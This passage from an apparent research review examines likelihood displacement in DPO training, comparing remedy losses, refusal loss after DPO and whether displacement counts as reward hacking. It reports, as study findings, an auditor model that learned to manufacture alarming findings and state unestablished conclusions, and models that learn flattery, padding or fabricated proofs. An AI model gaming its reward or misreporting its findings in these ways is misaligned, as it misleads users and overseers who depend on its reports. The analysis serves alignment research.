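The theories of displacement also give little reason to suspect these pairs. A refusal and a compliant answer differ greatly, so their CHES score should be low. Squeezing would favour refusals, which were the model's most likely answers before DPO. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, training on human-labelled pairs of this kind did not reduce refusals. The cluster is therefore only weak evidence of displacement.

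Pairs in which both responses are refusals are a more likely source. The OLMo 2 data may well contain many of them, because 20 models answered the harmful prompts. Two refusals usually differ in ways that have little to do with compliance, so a ranking by cosine would tend to place these pairs in the middle, where neither removal nor swapping would affect them. Neither study tested training without these pairs.

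### When removing the suspicious pairs changes little

Filtering worked much less well for some other behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues found several narrow effects of DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, identified the pairs that seemed responsible and retrained without them. The table shows results on 100 test prompts per behaviour, and lower numbers are better.

| Behaviour | After SFT | After DPO | After DPO without the suspected pairs |
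| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 28% |
| Writing a crude genre of fan fiction (content score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Inventing web links on sensitive topics (number of links) | 37 | 412 | 354 |

The increase in links, which also resembles reward hacking, is especially puzzling because Bhalla and colleagues undid only about 15% of it by removing 9,732 pairs with links in the preferred response. For the fan fiction, they found a much larger set of examples in the SFT data and suggest that other pairs encouraged fan fiction in general. More broadly, they think that narrow behaviours are tied to wider ones, so the model can learn a narrow behaviour from pairs that don't show it directly. This explanation doesn't require displacement, but it means that finding a cluster of bad pairs isn't enough to establish the cause.

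Other researchers had the same difficulty with supervised fine-tuning. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested many ways of finding the training examples that cause a behaviour. For most behaviours, filtering with any of them worked no better than removing examples at random. Removing 10% of the documents, chosen by these methods, did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". The methods did work in a test where the researchers had mixed data known to cause misaligned behaviour into harmless data.

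The loss of refusals seems closer to that last case. Removing 5% to 8% of the pairs had a large effect in five models, so the cause must be fairly concentrated. The pairs that reward compliance are the obvious candidate, and the evidence for them is much stronger than the evidence for displacement. That evidence covers the harm in those five models, not every side effect of DPO.

### How to separate the two causes

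A first step would be to measure the log probabilities of refusals before and after DPO, using only the pairs in which a refusal is the preferred response. If these log probabilities did not fall on average, displacement would be an unlikely explanation for the harm. A fall would still be ambiguous, because training on pairs in which compliance is preferred also lowers the probability of refusals.

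The second step would therefore be to remove every pair in which the preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses, then repeat the DPO stage. If the log probability of refusals still fell and harmful answers still increased, displacement would be the likely cause, since no remaining pair would directly reward compliance over refusal. If harmful answers stopped increasing, as they did with the 5% filter, the removed pairs would be the main cause of the original harm. Another run without the pairs in which both responses are refusals would show whether displacement from those pairs had added to the harm.

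A fall in the probability of the dataset's refusals could be benign, so both steps should also measure the log probabilities of refusals sampled from the SFT model and how often the trained model refuses new requests.

The first step needs no training and should be cheap. Xiao and Aranguri computed activations for all 378,000 pairs with the 7-billion-parameter SFT model in about 12 hours on an H100 chip, for roughly $30. Log probabilities come from the same kind of pass through the network, so computing them for both the SFT and DPO checkpoints should cost about twice as much.

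## What trials of remedies show about the cause

If displacement causes the harm, a loss that stops preferred responses from losing probability should produce a better model than DPO on the same data. Researchers have proposed many such losses, and trials of them can test this prediction. Preventing the loss of probability tends to preserve a model's existing knowledge, but it often improves the model's answers only slightly and sometimes makes them worse. None of the trials isolates the effect of displacement, because each remedy also changes something else, usually how strongly training changes the model.

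### How the remedies change the loss

The earlier example with three possible responses helps to compare the remedies. The preferred response's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in outcome A and falls to 0.2 in outcome B, but the DPO loss is the same in both. In the table, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the implicit rewards of the two responses, and $t^+$ and $t^-$ are their current probabilities divided by their reference probabilities.

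| Remedy | Loss on a pair | Start | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | $-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-)$ | 0.693 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| SFT term | $-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y^+)$ | 1.386 | 0.818 | 2.204 |
| DPO-Positive | $-\log\sigma\big(r^+-r^--\lambda\max(0,-r^+)\big)$ | 0.693 | 0.595 | 0.826 |
| Bounded-DPO | $-\log\sigma\big(r^+-\beta\log(\lambda t^-+1-\lambda)\big)$ | 0.693 | 0.645 | 0.707 |
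| Normalisation term | $-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-)+\lambda\Big(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+)+\bar\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\Big)^2$ | 0.693 | 0.595 | 2.579 |
| DPO-Shift | $-\log\sigma(r^+-f\,r^-)$ | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.601 |
| SquaredPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\frac{\log t^+}{t^+}-\beta\frac{\log t^-}{t^-}\big)$ | 0.693 | 0.361 | 0.003 |

(β is 0.1 throughout, α is 1 and $f$ is 0.95. λ is 5 for DPO-Positive, 0.5 for Bounded-DPO and 1 for the normalisation term.)

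The SFT term always pushes the preferred response's probability up. DPO-Positive, devised by Pal and colleagues for Smaug, adds a penalty only when the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference model. The upward push is then 1 + λ times as strong as the downward one. Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, mixes the reference model into the dispreferred term, which limits how much the loss can fall when a dispreferred response's probability is pushed towards zero. They proved that with a single pair and a steadily falling loss, the preferred response keeps at least 1 − λ times its reference probability. The normalisation term of Im and colleagues holds the total probability of the pair steady. It uses $\bar\pi$, the response's probability raised to the power of 1/length, because the raw probabilities of long responses are tiny and very sensitive to length.

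With these four remedies, outcome B has a higher loss than the starting point, so a run on this pair can't end at B if its loss keeps falling. DPO-Shift makes the upward push only $1/f$ times as strong as the downward one, and its loss is nearly the same for the two outcomes.

SquaredPO, from Pipano and colleagues, has a much lower loss in outcome B than in outcome A. Its protection seems to come from the push fading early. If β is 0.01, as in their runs, and the preferred response's log probability stays fixed, the dispreferred response's log probability must fall by 200 for the margin to reach 2 under DPO, but by only about 3.9 under SquaredPO.

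Reward calibration, the rescaling by Chen and colleagues described earlier, keeps the ratio $d_w/d_l$ inside the disentanglement band without changing the loss. The geometric middle of that band is the length of the dispreferred response's gradient divided by that of the preferred one. If the dispreferred response's gradient is 1.5 times as long, the upward push should be about 1.5 times as strong as the downward push.

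Some losses automatically adjust the balance between the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the dispreferred one. In DIL-BCE, one of the losses Chen and colleagues compare, the upward weight is $1/(1+t^+)$ and the downward weight is $t^-/(1+t^-)$. If both responses have dropped to a tenth of their reference probability, the upward push is ten times as strong as the downward one. Chen and colleagues don't think it is always best to keep the preferred response's probability up. The benefit of calibration also varied widely between models.

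### When the SFT term takes over

An SFT term strong enough to stop the fall can overwhelm the preference training. Cho and colleagues compared how strongly the DPO and SFT terms push up the preferred response. DPO's push always has a weight below β and fades as the margin grows, while the SFT term's weight stays at α. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, which they call common settings, the SFT term's push has at least ten times the weight of DPO's, and 20 times at the start of training. When they plotted the loss for several values of α, values of 0.1 and below did not fix DPO's problem, and a value of 10 favoured models far from the reference. The SFT term in the Llama 2 runs was far weaker than this, because the team divided it by the length of the response.

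Cho and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Preferred responses lost probability under plain DPO and gained it under all three remedies. Training with the SFT term pushed their probability close to 1 and moved the model far from the reference model, while DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO kept it close. The next table gives their benchmark scores from separate, more ordinary training runs.

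| | DPO | DPO with SFT term | DPO-Positive | Bounded-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.25 | 25.95 | 26.46 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.73 | 73.53 | 72.46 | 74.28 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.45 | 26.91 | 29.04 | 29.95 |

The remedies did better than DPO in seven of nine comparisons, but never by more than 2.5 points. Each score comes from a single run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so chance could explain most of these gaps. By contrast, an SFT term raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K by about 11 points. The remedies may have helped less in the nine comparisons because Cho and colleagues had already run SFT on the preferred responses, leaving less to learn from them.

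### Old skills against better answers

Im and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of quality, training three models on UltraFeedback for one pass with each loss. The first three rows of the table give the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the other three give the average score on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

| | Before | DPO | With normalisation term | With SFT term | DPO-Positive |
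| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 20.1 | 18.2 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8 | 21.7 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 15.9 |
| AlpacaEval, OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 64.9 | 62.1 | 64.0 | 68.8 | 65.8 |
| Tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.2 | 65.0 | 71.2 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| Tests, OLMo-7B-SFT | 61.5 | 59.9 | 62.2 | 56.6 | 62.8 |

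DPO improved the answers of all three models but lowered all three test averages. DPO-Positive raised the test averages by about one point each, but it left the answers no better than before training and made Llama's worse.

The loss with the normalisation term did better than DPO on both measures in every model. In Llama it also kept the preferred responses at about their original likelihood, whereas DPO lowered it. This is some of the better evidence that displacement does harm. Unlike DPO, the modified loss also divides by response length, but Im and colleagues got lower AlpacaEval scores when they kept the division and dropped the term. Adding the term to SimPO, a related loss without a reference model, had mixed effects. In Llama it raised the test average and slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score. In OLMo it raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.2 to 8.7, but the test average fell by 4.8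 points during training, compared with 0.7 points under plain SimPO.

The SFT term damaged Llama badly, even though Im and colleagues had tuned the settings of each method. After training with this term, the implicit reward ranked the preferred response higher in only 37.7% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 74.7% after DPO. The model seems to have mostly learned to imitate the preferred responses. If those responses were weaker than what Llama could already write, imitating them would make its answers worse.

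### More likelihood, smaller margin

A theorem in *DPO-Shift* describes the trade-off in this kind of remedy. Compared with one step of DPO, one step of DPO-Shift changes the average log probability of preferred responses by $(1-f)\,u_1$ and a smoothed measure of how often the model ranks pairs correctly by $(1-f)\,u_2$. Apart from positive factors, $u_1$ is the inner product of the two responses' gradients, and $u_2$ is that inner product minus the squared length of the dispreferred response's gradient. On test pairs from UltraFeedback, with Llama 3-8B after SFT, $u_1$ was positive for 71.4% of pairs and $u_2$ was negative for 81.7%. Lowering $f$ therefore usually raises the preferred response's probability but makes the ranking worse.

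The next table gives the MT-Bench scores, out of 10, for several values of $f$. Preferred responses are most likely at $f = 0.5$ and least likely under DPO.

| | $f$ = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | DPO ($f$ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3-8B | 6.12 | 6.73 | 6.74 | 6.44 | 6.51 |
| Qwen 2-7B | 6.15 | 6.87 | 6.73 | 6.88 | 6.88 |

Both models gave their worst answers under the strongest shift. A mild shift may have helped Llama, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so gaps of 0.2 are weak evidence. At an $f$ of 0.95, the preferred responses had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO, so an average token in them was about 4.2 times as likely. Yet neither model scored higher than with DPO. In a separate comparison, a judge model favoured DPO-Shift over DPO for values of $f$ near 1. But the judge also had to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's preferred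 response, and DPO-Shift makes that response more likely.

The same researchers also tried the reverse, setting $f$ to 1.05, and Llama 3-8B soon wrote unreadable text. When $f$ is above 1, lowering both log probabilities by the same amount widens the margin, so the loss directly favours displacement. Extreme displacement can therefore ruin a model of this size, but this doesn't mean the amount under ordinary DPO does noticeable harm.

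Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, compared several remedies on the same model, Pythia-410M, with 5,000 pairs of human preferences between assistant replies. Their own method multiplies $r^-$ by a gate,

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s-0.1)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the dispreferred response's tokens. The gate is close to 1 when $s$ is well above 0.1, and below 0.01 when $s$ is near zero, so the downward push mostly stops once a response has become very unlikely. The table gives changes in log probability on held-out data.

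| | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses | Gap between preferred and dispreferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | +14.5 |
| DPO after SFT on both responses | −12.2 | −20.3 | +8.9 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.1 | +14.8 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | +8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | +7.8 |
| Gated DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 | +8.5 |

(Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets.)

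The three losses that stopped or nearly stopped the fall also widened the gap only slightly more than half as much as DPO did. They may work partly by training the model less, which would limit any side effect of training, not only displacement.

The tests of answer quality support this doubt. Mouiche and Bahi had two judge models compare gated and ungated versions of four losses on 30 UltraFeedback prompts, for Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B. Across the 32 comparisons, the gated version's win rate ranged from 52.0% to 68.7%. But LLaMA-7B showed no displacement on UltraFeedback, since its preferred responses gained 1.13 in log probability under plain DPO. If the gate improved that model's answers, it must have done so in some way other than by preventing displacement. With only 30 prompts, though, many of these win rates could be above 50% by luck.

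### Pairs that the remedies handle poorly

Filtering by CHES score removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement, but two groups have argued that this discards useful data. Pang and colleagues also trained on the difficult pairs, using MixDPO, a method that accounts for difficulty when scheduling the data. It consistently did better than DPO-Positive, Cal-DPO and DPO with an SFT term, which were all designed to prevent displacement. Preventing displacement is therefore apparently not enough to make the best use of difficult pairs.

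*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, and combines the yes-or-no results into an update direction. Training therefore never takes a gradient step on a DPO-style loss for these pairs. The paper reports better length-adjusted win rates for models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and changes in likelihood that are consistent with less displacement.

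### The best likelihood is in the middle

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, asked whether higher likelihood is worth pursuing. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops widening the likelihood gap between the two responses once it is large enough. They used six settings for each loss, which produced models with very different likelihoods for the preferred responses. They used a separate reward model to compare these models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models.

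The best results often came from models in the middle of the range, both for the likelihood of preferred responses and for the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses. The models with the highest likelihood or the widest gap did not give the best answers. A curve with one bend fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability about 25% more closely than a straight line, at both model sizes. Answer length did not correlate significantly with likelihood, so a judge's preference for long answers probably doesn't explain the pattern.

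Shi and colleagues also added an SFT term to DPO and tested four weights for it at each of three values of β. Where the term barely changed the likelihood of preferred responses, it also barely changed answer quality. They conclude that the term can be used to control likelihood, but that likelihood can still end up too high.

Higher likelihood improved a model's recall of facts on two question-answering datasets. Lower likelihood made its answers more varied, which seemed to help on new prompts up to a point. For DPO and IPO, the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens often showed when that point had been reached. At first these probabilities became more even, as tokens from the preferred responses lost probability to other plausible ones. Later they became less even as the other tokens came to dominate, and the win probability often started to fall at about the same time. With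 the hinge loss, the sign was instead a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens, and the output became more random.

This could help detect when displacement is turning from benign to harmful without anyone having to judge answers. However, it is only a correlation. Changing β or the loss alters much more than likelihood, and the scores come from a reward model, not people.

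Most later results on chat fit the idea that a middle range of likelihood works best. DPO-Shift scored worst where likelihood was highest. In trials by Im and colleagues, the normalisation term, which kept likelihood roughly level, gave better answers than DPO, while DPO-Positive and the SFT term gave worse ones. Mathematics is the main exception. Llama 2 did best there with the SFT term, perhaps because variety matters less when only a few answers are right.

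### The benefit grows with longer training

In their Reddit experiment, Pipano and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the summaries Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote after training with those it wrote before. With DPO, the win rate fell from 51.8% after one pass over the data to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while with SquaredPO it was 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0%. On AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, the DPO and SquaredPO versions were practically equal after one pass.

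After the first pass of DPO, preferred responses had already lost probability, but the summaries were no worse than before. The probability kept falling as the summaries deteriorated, which fits the idea that only a large fall is harmful. But SquaredPO hardly beat the original model at any point. Because its training signal fades so early, it could have avoided the damage simply by changing the model very little, and stopping DPO after one pass would have worked just as well. Pipano and colleagues note that they didn't tune SquaredPO's settings, so it might do better with tuning.

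### Models that read images

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, blame displacement for hallucinations in models that take images as input. Good and bad descriptions of the same picture share many correct words. Lowering the probability of the bad description could make those words less likely too, so that the model relies more on what usually appears in text than on what is in the picture.

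Their loss is $-\log\sigma(r^+-\hat\alpha\,r^-)$, with

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{r^+-0.1\,(|y^+|+|y^-|)}{r^-}$$

limited to values between 0.3 and 0.95. With two responses of 100 tokens each, the target margin is 20. If $r^+$ is 5 and $r^-$ is −10, the margin is below the target and $\hat\alpha$ takes its highest value. If $r^-$ drops to −20, the margin is 25 and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.75, so the downward push gets weaker.

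InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were trained on about 320,000 private pairs. The table shows the models' scores on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image.

| | Before | DPO | IPO | DPO-Shift | ACPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 88.80 | 86.85 | 85.57 | 86.87 | 89.32 |
| 14 billion | 88.48 | 86.89 | 88.71 | 89.00 | 89.22 |

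DPO made both models hallucinate more, and ACPO reversed this. The 14-billion-parameter model also scored higher on an instruction-following test with ACPO (0.57) than with DPO (0.50) or before training (0.48).

The cause is less certain than Huang and colleagues suggest. In their plot of a DPO run, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose, then declined, and ended near +2. At a β of 0.1, a reward of +2 means a log probability 20 higher than under the reference model, so this run had no displacement by the formal definition. The harm may have come from the decline after the peak or from something else. In the IPO run they plotted, the rewards of preferred responses barely changed, yet the 8-billion-parameter model's POPE score fell more with IPO than with DPO.

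### Which tasks gain, and up to what size

Preventing the fall in likelihood helps most in tasks such as mathematics, factual recall and refusals, where there are few right answers or the model already has the behaviour that the developer wants to keep. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's, a loss that limited displacement reduced needless refusals. For ordinary chat the gains are smaller and less consistent, and forcing the likelihood up can make answers worse. Displacement is therefore a plausible cause of some of DPO's side effects, but lower likelihood alone is a poor sign that a model's answers have become worse.

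The largest controlled trial used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, but it tested only the SFT term and only on reasoning tasks. Shi and colleagues tested models of up to 35 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues up to 14 billion. The trials of DPO-Shift, Bounded-DPO, SquaredPO, the gate and the normalisation term all used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. NVIDIA and Meta used an SFT term in their 340- and 405-billion-parameter models, respectively, but neither published a comparison with the same model trained without it.

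## Is displacement a form of reward hacking?

In some tests of remedies for displacement, answers improved or held steady while the preferred responses lost a moderate amount of probability, but got worse when that probability fell further. Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation, which is closely related to reward hacking, and some now classify displacement as a form of reward hacking. The classification matters because the usual remedy for reward hacking is a better training signal, which may do nothing for displacement. Displacement and reward hacking occur together in some training runs, but each also occurs without the other. In reinforcement learning, where the reward is explicit, displacement seems to be more a cause of unstable training than a form of reward hacking.

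### What plays the part of the reward

Rosu and Wang (2026) report a recent example of reward hacking in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried a score for how concerning the auditor's findings were, and a yes-or-no reward on models in which they had planted a behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to score well by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

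Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a score after the real quality of the work has started to fall. For example, an auditor might at first earn higher scores by finding more real problems, but later earn still higher scores only by exaggerating, which makes the audits worse.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^\star(x,y)$ for the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for a stand-in. Developers want a high $r^\star$ but can only train on $\tilde r$. Reward hacking occurs when training moves probability to answers with a high $\tilde r$ and a lower $r^\star$. Padding and flattery are the most familiar cases. Raters tend to like thorough and agreeable answers, so a model can raise its score by adding words or by agreeing with the user.

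To apply this definition to DPO, we have to decide what $\tilde r$ is. In RLHF, it is the reward model. DPO has no reward model, but three things could take its place.

- The labels record which of two responses a rater preferred. They are the only judgement of quality in the data, but they cover only the responses in the pairs.
- The margin is what the DPO loss actually improves. It also depends only on those responses.
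- The implicit reward covers every possible response, but it measures how much more likely a response has become and not how good anyone thinks it is.

Using the implicit reward makes the argument circular, because a response that gains probability has a high implicit reward simply for having gained it. Averaged over the model's own answers, the implicit reward equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the reference model. Any change makes this average positive, so it makes little sense to call an increase reward hacking. In the example with three responses, this average is 0.027 for outcome A, which the developer wanted, and 0.136 for outcome B, in which the third response takes over. Outcome B scores five times as high only because the model has moved further from the reference model.

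### The 2024 scaling study

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) concede that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for DPO and related methods. They therefore compared the quality of a model's answers with the model's distance from the reference model, without using the training signal.

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss like the one that Shi and colleagues tested. For each loss and model size, they tried seven values of β, with one pass over the data and four intermediate checkpoints. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset, and distance by the KL divergence, which β is supposed to limit.

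With all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), the win rate first rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model. Runs that allowed a large distance did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse, so the decline did not require repeated passes over the same pairs. IPO kept models closer to the reference at the same β and was less prone to the decline, while DPO and SLiC behaved alike. Gemma 2 2B and a dialogue dataset from Anthropic gave similar results.

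Earlier work on RLHF had described the same rise and fall with the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $R$ is the quality, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is back at its starting level at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found that this formula fitted their win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ did about as well, so the fit supports the existence of a hump more than this particular law.

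Model size made a large difference. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference model, performed poorly and started to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. This comparison of sizes is cleaner than most in displacement research because the three models come from one family and went through the same training. The result is mildly encouraging for larger models, but the range of sizes is narrow, and Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger ones.

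Later work has extended these findings to other models more than to much larger ones. Shi and colleagues tested models with up to 35 billion parameters and also found the best answers in the middle of the range. Im and colleagues looked for a cause that applies to losses with and without a reference model, since most earlier explanations covered only one type.

### Falling likelihood in the same runs

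Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether displacement could explain the decline by plotting win rates against the average implicit reward of preferred responses to held-out posts. The curve had the same shape, with summaries improving as the preferred responses lost likelihood, up to a point, and then getting worse. They conclude that falling likelihoods "are not necessarily an issue for performance" and that improvement even requires them.

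But the plot is weaker evidence than it seems. The identity in *From r to Q* implies that, when the model has first gone through SFT on the preferred responses, their average implicit reward is roughly a measure of distance. A hump in one measure of distance more or less guarantees a hump in the other, so the plot can't show whether the harm comes from displacement or from some other result of moving too far.

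The claim that improvement requires the preferred responses to become less likely is also too general. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved most on school mathematics when an SFT term made the preferred solutions more likely. The claim may still hold for models that have gone through SFT on the preferred responses, as these had.

The training statistics also did not predict quality. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly both had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation between ranking accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. The relation disappeared among models of the same size. Over-optimisation in RLHF usually means that a score climbs while quality drops, whereas the score in these runs was closer to uninformative about quality.

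### Why displacement looks like over-optimisation

Im and colleagues call likelihood displacement a "common, concerning manifestation of over-optimization", and trace both displacement and over-optimisation to the missing normalisation of the implicit reward. They present this classification as background to their method, not as a finding. In both cases the objective improves while behaviour gets worse, but there is also a good argument for the classification beyond this similarity.

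People usually explain over-optimisation in RLHF in two ways. Either the reward model gives wrong scores to answers unlike its training data, or it has learned to reward features, such as length, that merely correlate with good answers. Displacement resembles the first problem, since the DPO loss hardly constrains responses outside the data.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with two raters who disagree. One prefers response 1 to response 2, and the other has the opposite preference. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained model does so too. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for three responses are optimal, but so are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, although no rater ever saw response 3. (The disagreement matters because with a single consistent label the loss has no finite optimum and can always fall a little further.)

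Rafailov and colleagues then tested the effect of training in a small artificial task. A simple neural network chose one of three actions at each step, and the data contained one preference between two sequences of actions. After SFT on the preferred sequence, they trained the network with DPO, IPO or SLiC. All three losses made the sequences in the pair less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. This is displacement, and they present it as the reason these methods over-optimise.

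Displacement can also fit the account of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues, who argue that any training signal compresses what people value into something simpler, so very different behaviours can get the same score. For example, a checker that only reads the final answer may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. Similarly, the DPO loss does not distinguish outcome A from outcome B. They name DPO, together with reinforcement learning, as a method that pushes models into such blind spots.

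### Why it doesn't look like a hack

A loss that fails to penalise a bad outcome makes that outcome possible, but reward hacking also requires a training signal that favours it. In RLHF, models learn to pad their answers because the reward model gives padded answers high scores and the algorithm reinforces high-scoring answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No over Never, it started to answer Yes, although nothing in the training signal favoured Yes. No reward model or rater had ever scored Yes, and a rater choosing between No and Yes on those prompts would presumably have picked No.

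The timing also fits badly. Over-optimisation is too much of something that helped at first, and it should get worse with more training. The gain for Yes came within five steps on one correctly labelled prompt, and then faded. (Timing alone isn't decisive, since the smallest Pythia model also began to decline almost at once.)

Model size is another point of difference. According to Wang and colleagues, reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable, because stronger models are better at finding gaps in a signal. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, also describe hacks as becoming more varied and sophisticated with capability, and point to recent frontier models that still hack their rewards. In the Pythia models, by contrast, over-optimisation became milder with size. The two trends don't contradict each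 other, because they come from different kinds of training and very different ranges of size. But they mean it would be a mistake to call displacement a form of reward hacking and expect it to grow with capability for that reason. Larger models are better at searching for high-scoring answers, and plain DPO on a fixed dataset involves no search.

Finally, a model can exploit a preference for long answers without any displacement. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a model's own summaries predicted their implicit reward. Length was a better predictor in weaker models and in runs that had to stay close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, relies on simple features of the data. On this account, the model correctly learns that the longer response often won, but then relies on that pattern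 too much.

### Four combinations

Displacement is not simply a kind of reward hacking, because it can occur without reward hacking. The table has an example for each combination of displacement and reward hacking. The two examples in the upper row come from the Llama 2 experiments on GSM8K, and the two in the lower row are constructed.

| | Preferred responses gain probability | Preferred responses lose probability |
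| --- | --- | --- |
| No reward hacking | With an SFT term, Llama-2-70B-Chat solved 73.1% of problems, up from 55.6% | With plain DPO, the same model solved 61.8%, up from 55.6% |
| Reward hacking | Raters preferred a flattering answer to an honest one, and its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.80 | Raters preferred a slightly padded answer, and the model moves on to far longer ones that are mostly padding |

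The constructed case on the lower left is outcome A with a bad label. The DPO loss, the margin and the probabilities are all what a developer would want, but the model flatters its users. Monitoring the likelihood of preferred responses would not reveal this fault. The case on the lower right is probably common in milder form. Raters rewarded length, so the model writes answers longer than any in the data, and the preferred responses lose probability to them. In earlier work that Rafailov and colleagues cite, DPO made summaries longer, but win rates did not improve after a certain point.

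Displacement and reward hacking can each occur without the other. Whether catastrophic displacement counts as reward hacking, as in the No-over-Never runs or the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, depends on the definition. These cases qualify if reward hacking means that the training objective improves while behaviour gets worse, but not if it means that the model moves towards answers the signal scores highly, because the signal does not score the answers that gained probability.

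The narrower definition is more useful because it picks out cases with a common remedy. Developers can correct a signal that scores flattery too highly, but a label that prefers "No" to "Never" contains no error to correct. The extra made-up links that Llama-3.1-8B produced after DPO are harder to classify, because removing the pairs with links in the preferred response barely helped.

One could settle such cases by training a separate reward model on the same pairs and using it to score the answers that gained probability. High scores would suggest that the model had exploited a flaw in the preferences. Low scores would mean that DPO had moved the model against the preferences it was meant to teach, which is displacement rather than hacking. A reward model can also misjudge unfamiliar answers, but this test avoids the circularity of the implicit reward.

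### When the reward is explicit

Displacement is easier to compare with reward hacking in reinforcement learning, because the reward and the likelihood of good answers are measured separately. The most relevant work is on GRPO, which scores each sampled answer against the others in its group.

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and a share $p$ of the group is right, GRPO pushes each right answer up with weight $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong answer down with weight $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. When six of eight answers are right, these weights are 0.58 and 1.73. The total upward and downward weights are equal (6 × 0.58 and 2 × 1.73 are both about 3.5), much as DPO pushes equally in both directions. As the model gets better at a question, GRPO pushes each remaining wrong answer down harder.

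*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, which introduced the term lazy likelihood displacement, measured how a single GRPO update changes the log probability of a model's right answers. It tested two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on competition problems from the MATH dataset, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on harder problems. The model attempted each question eight times. If the attempts included both right and wrong answers, the researchers made one update on that question, recorded the change, and reset the model before the next question.

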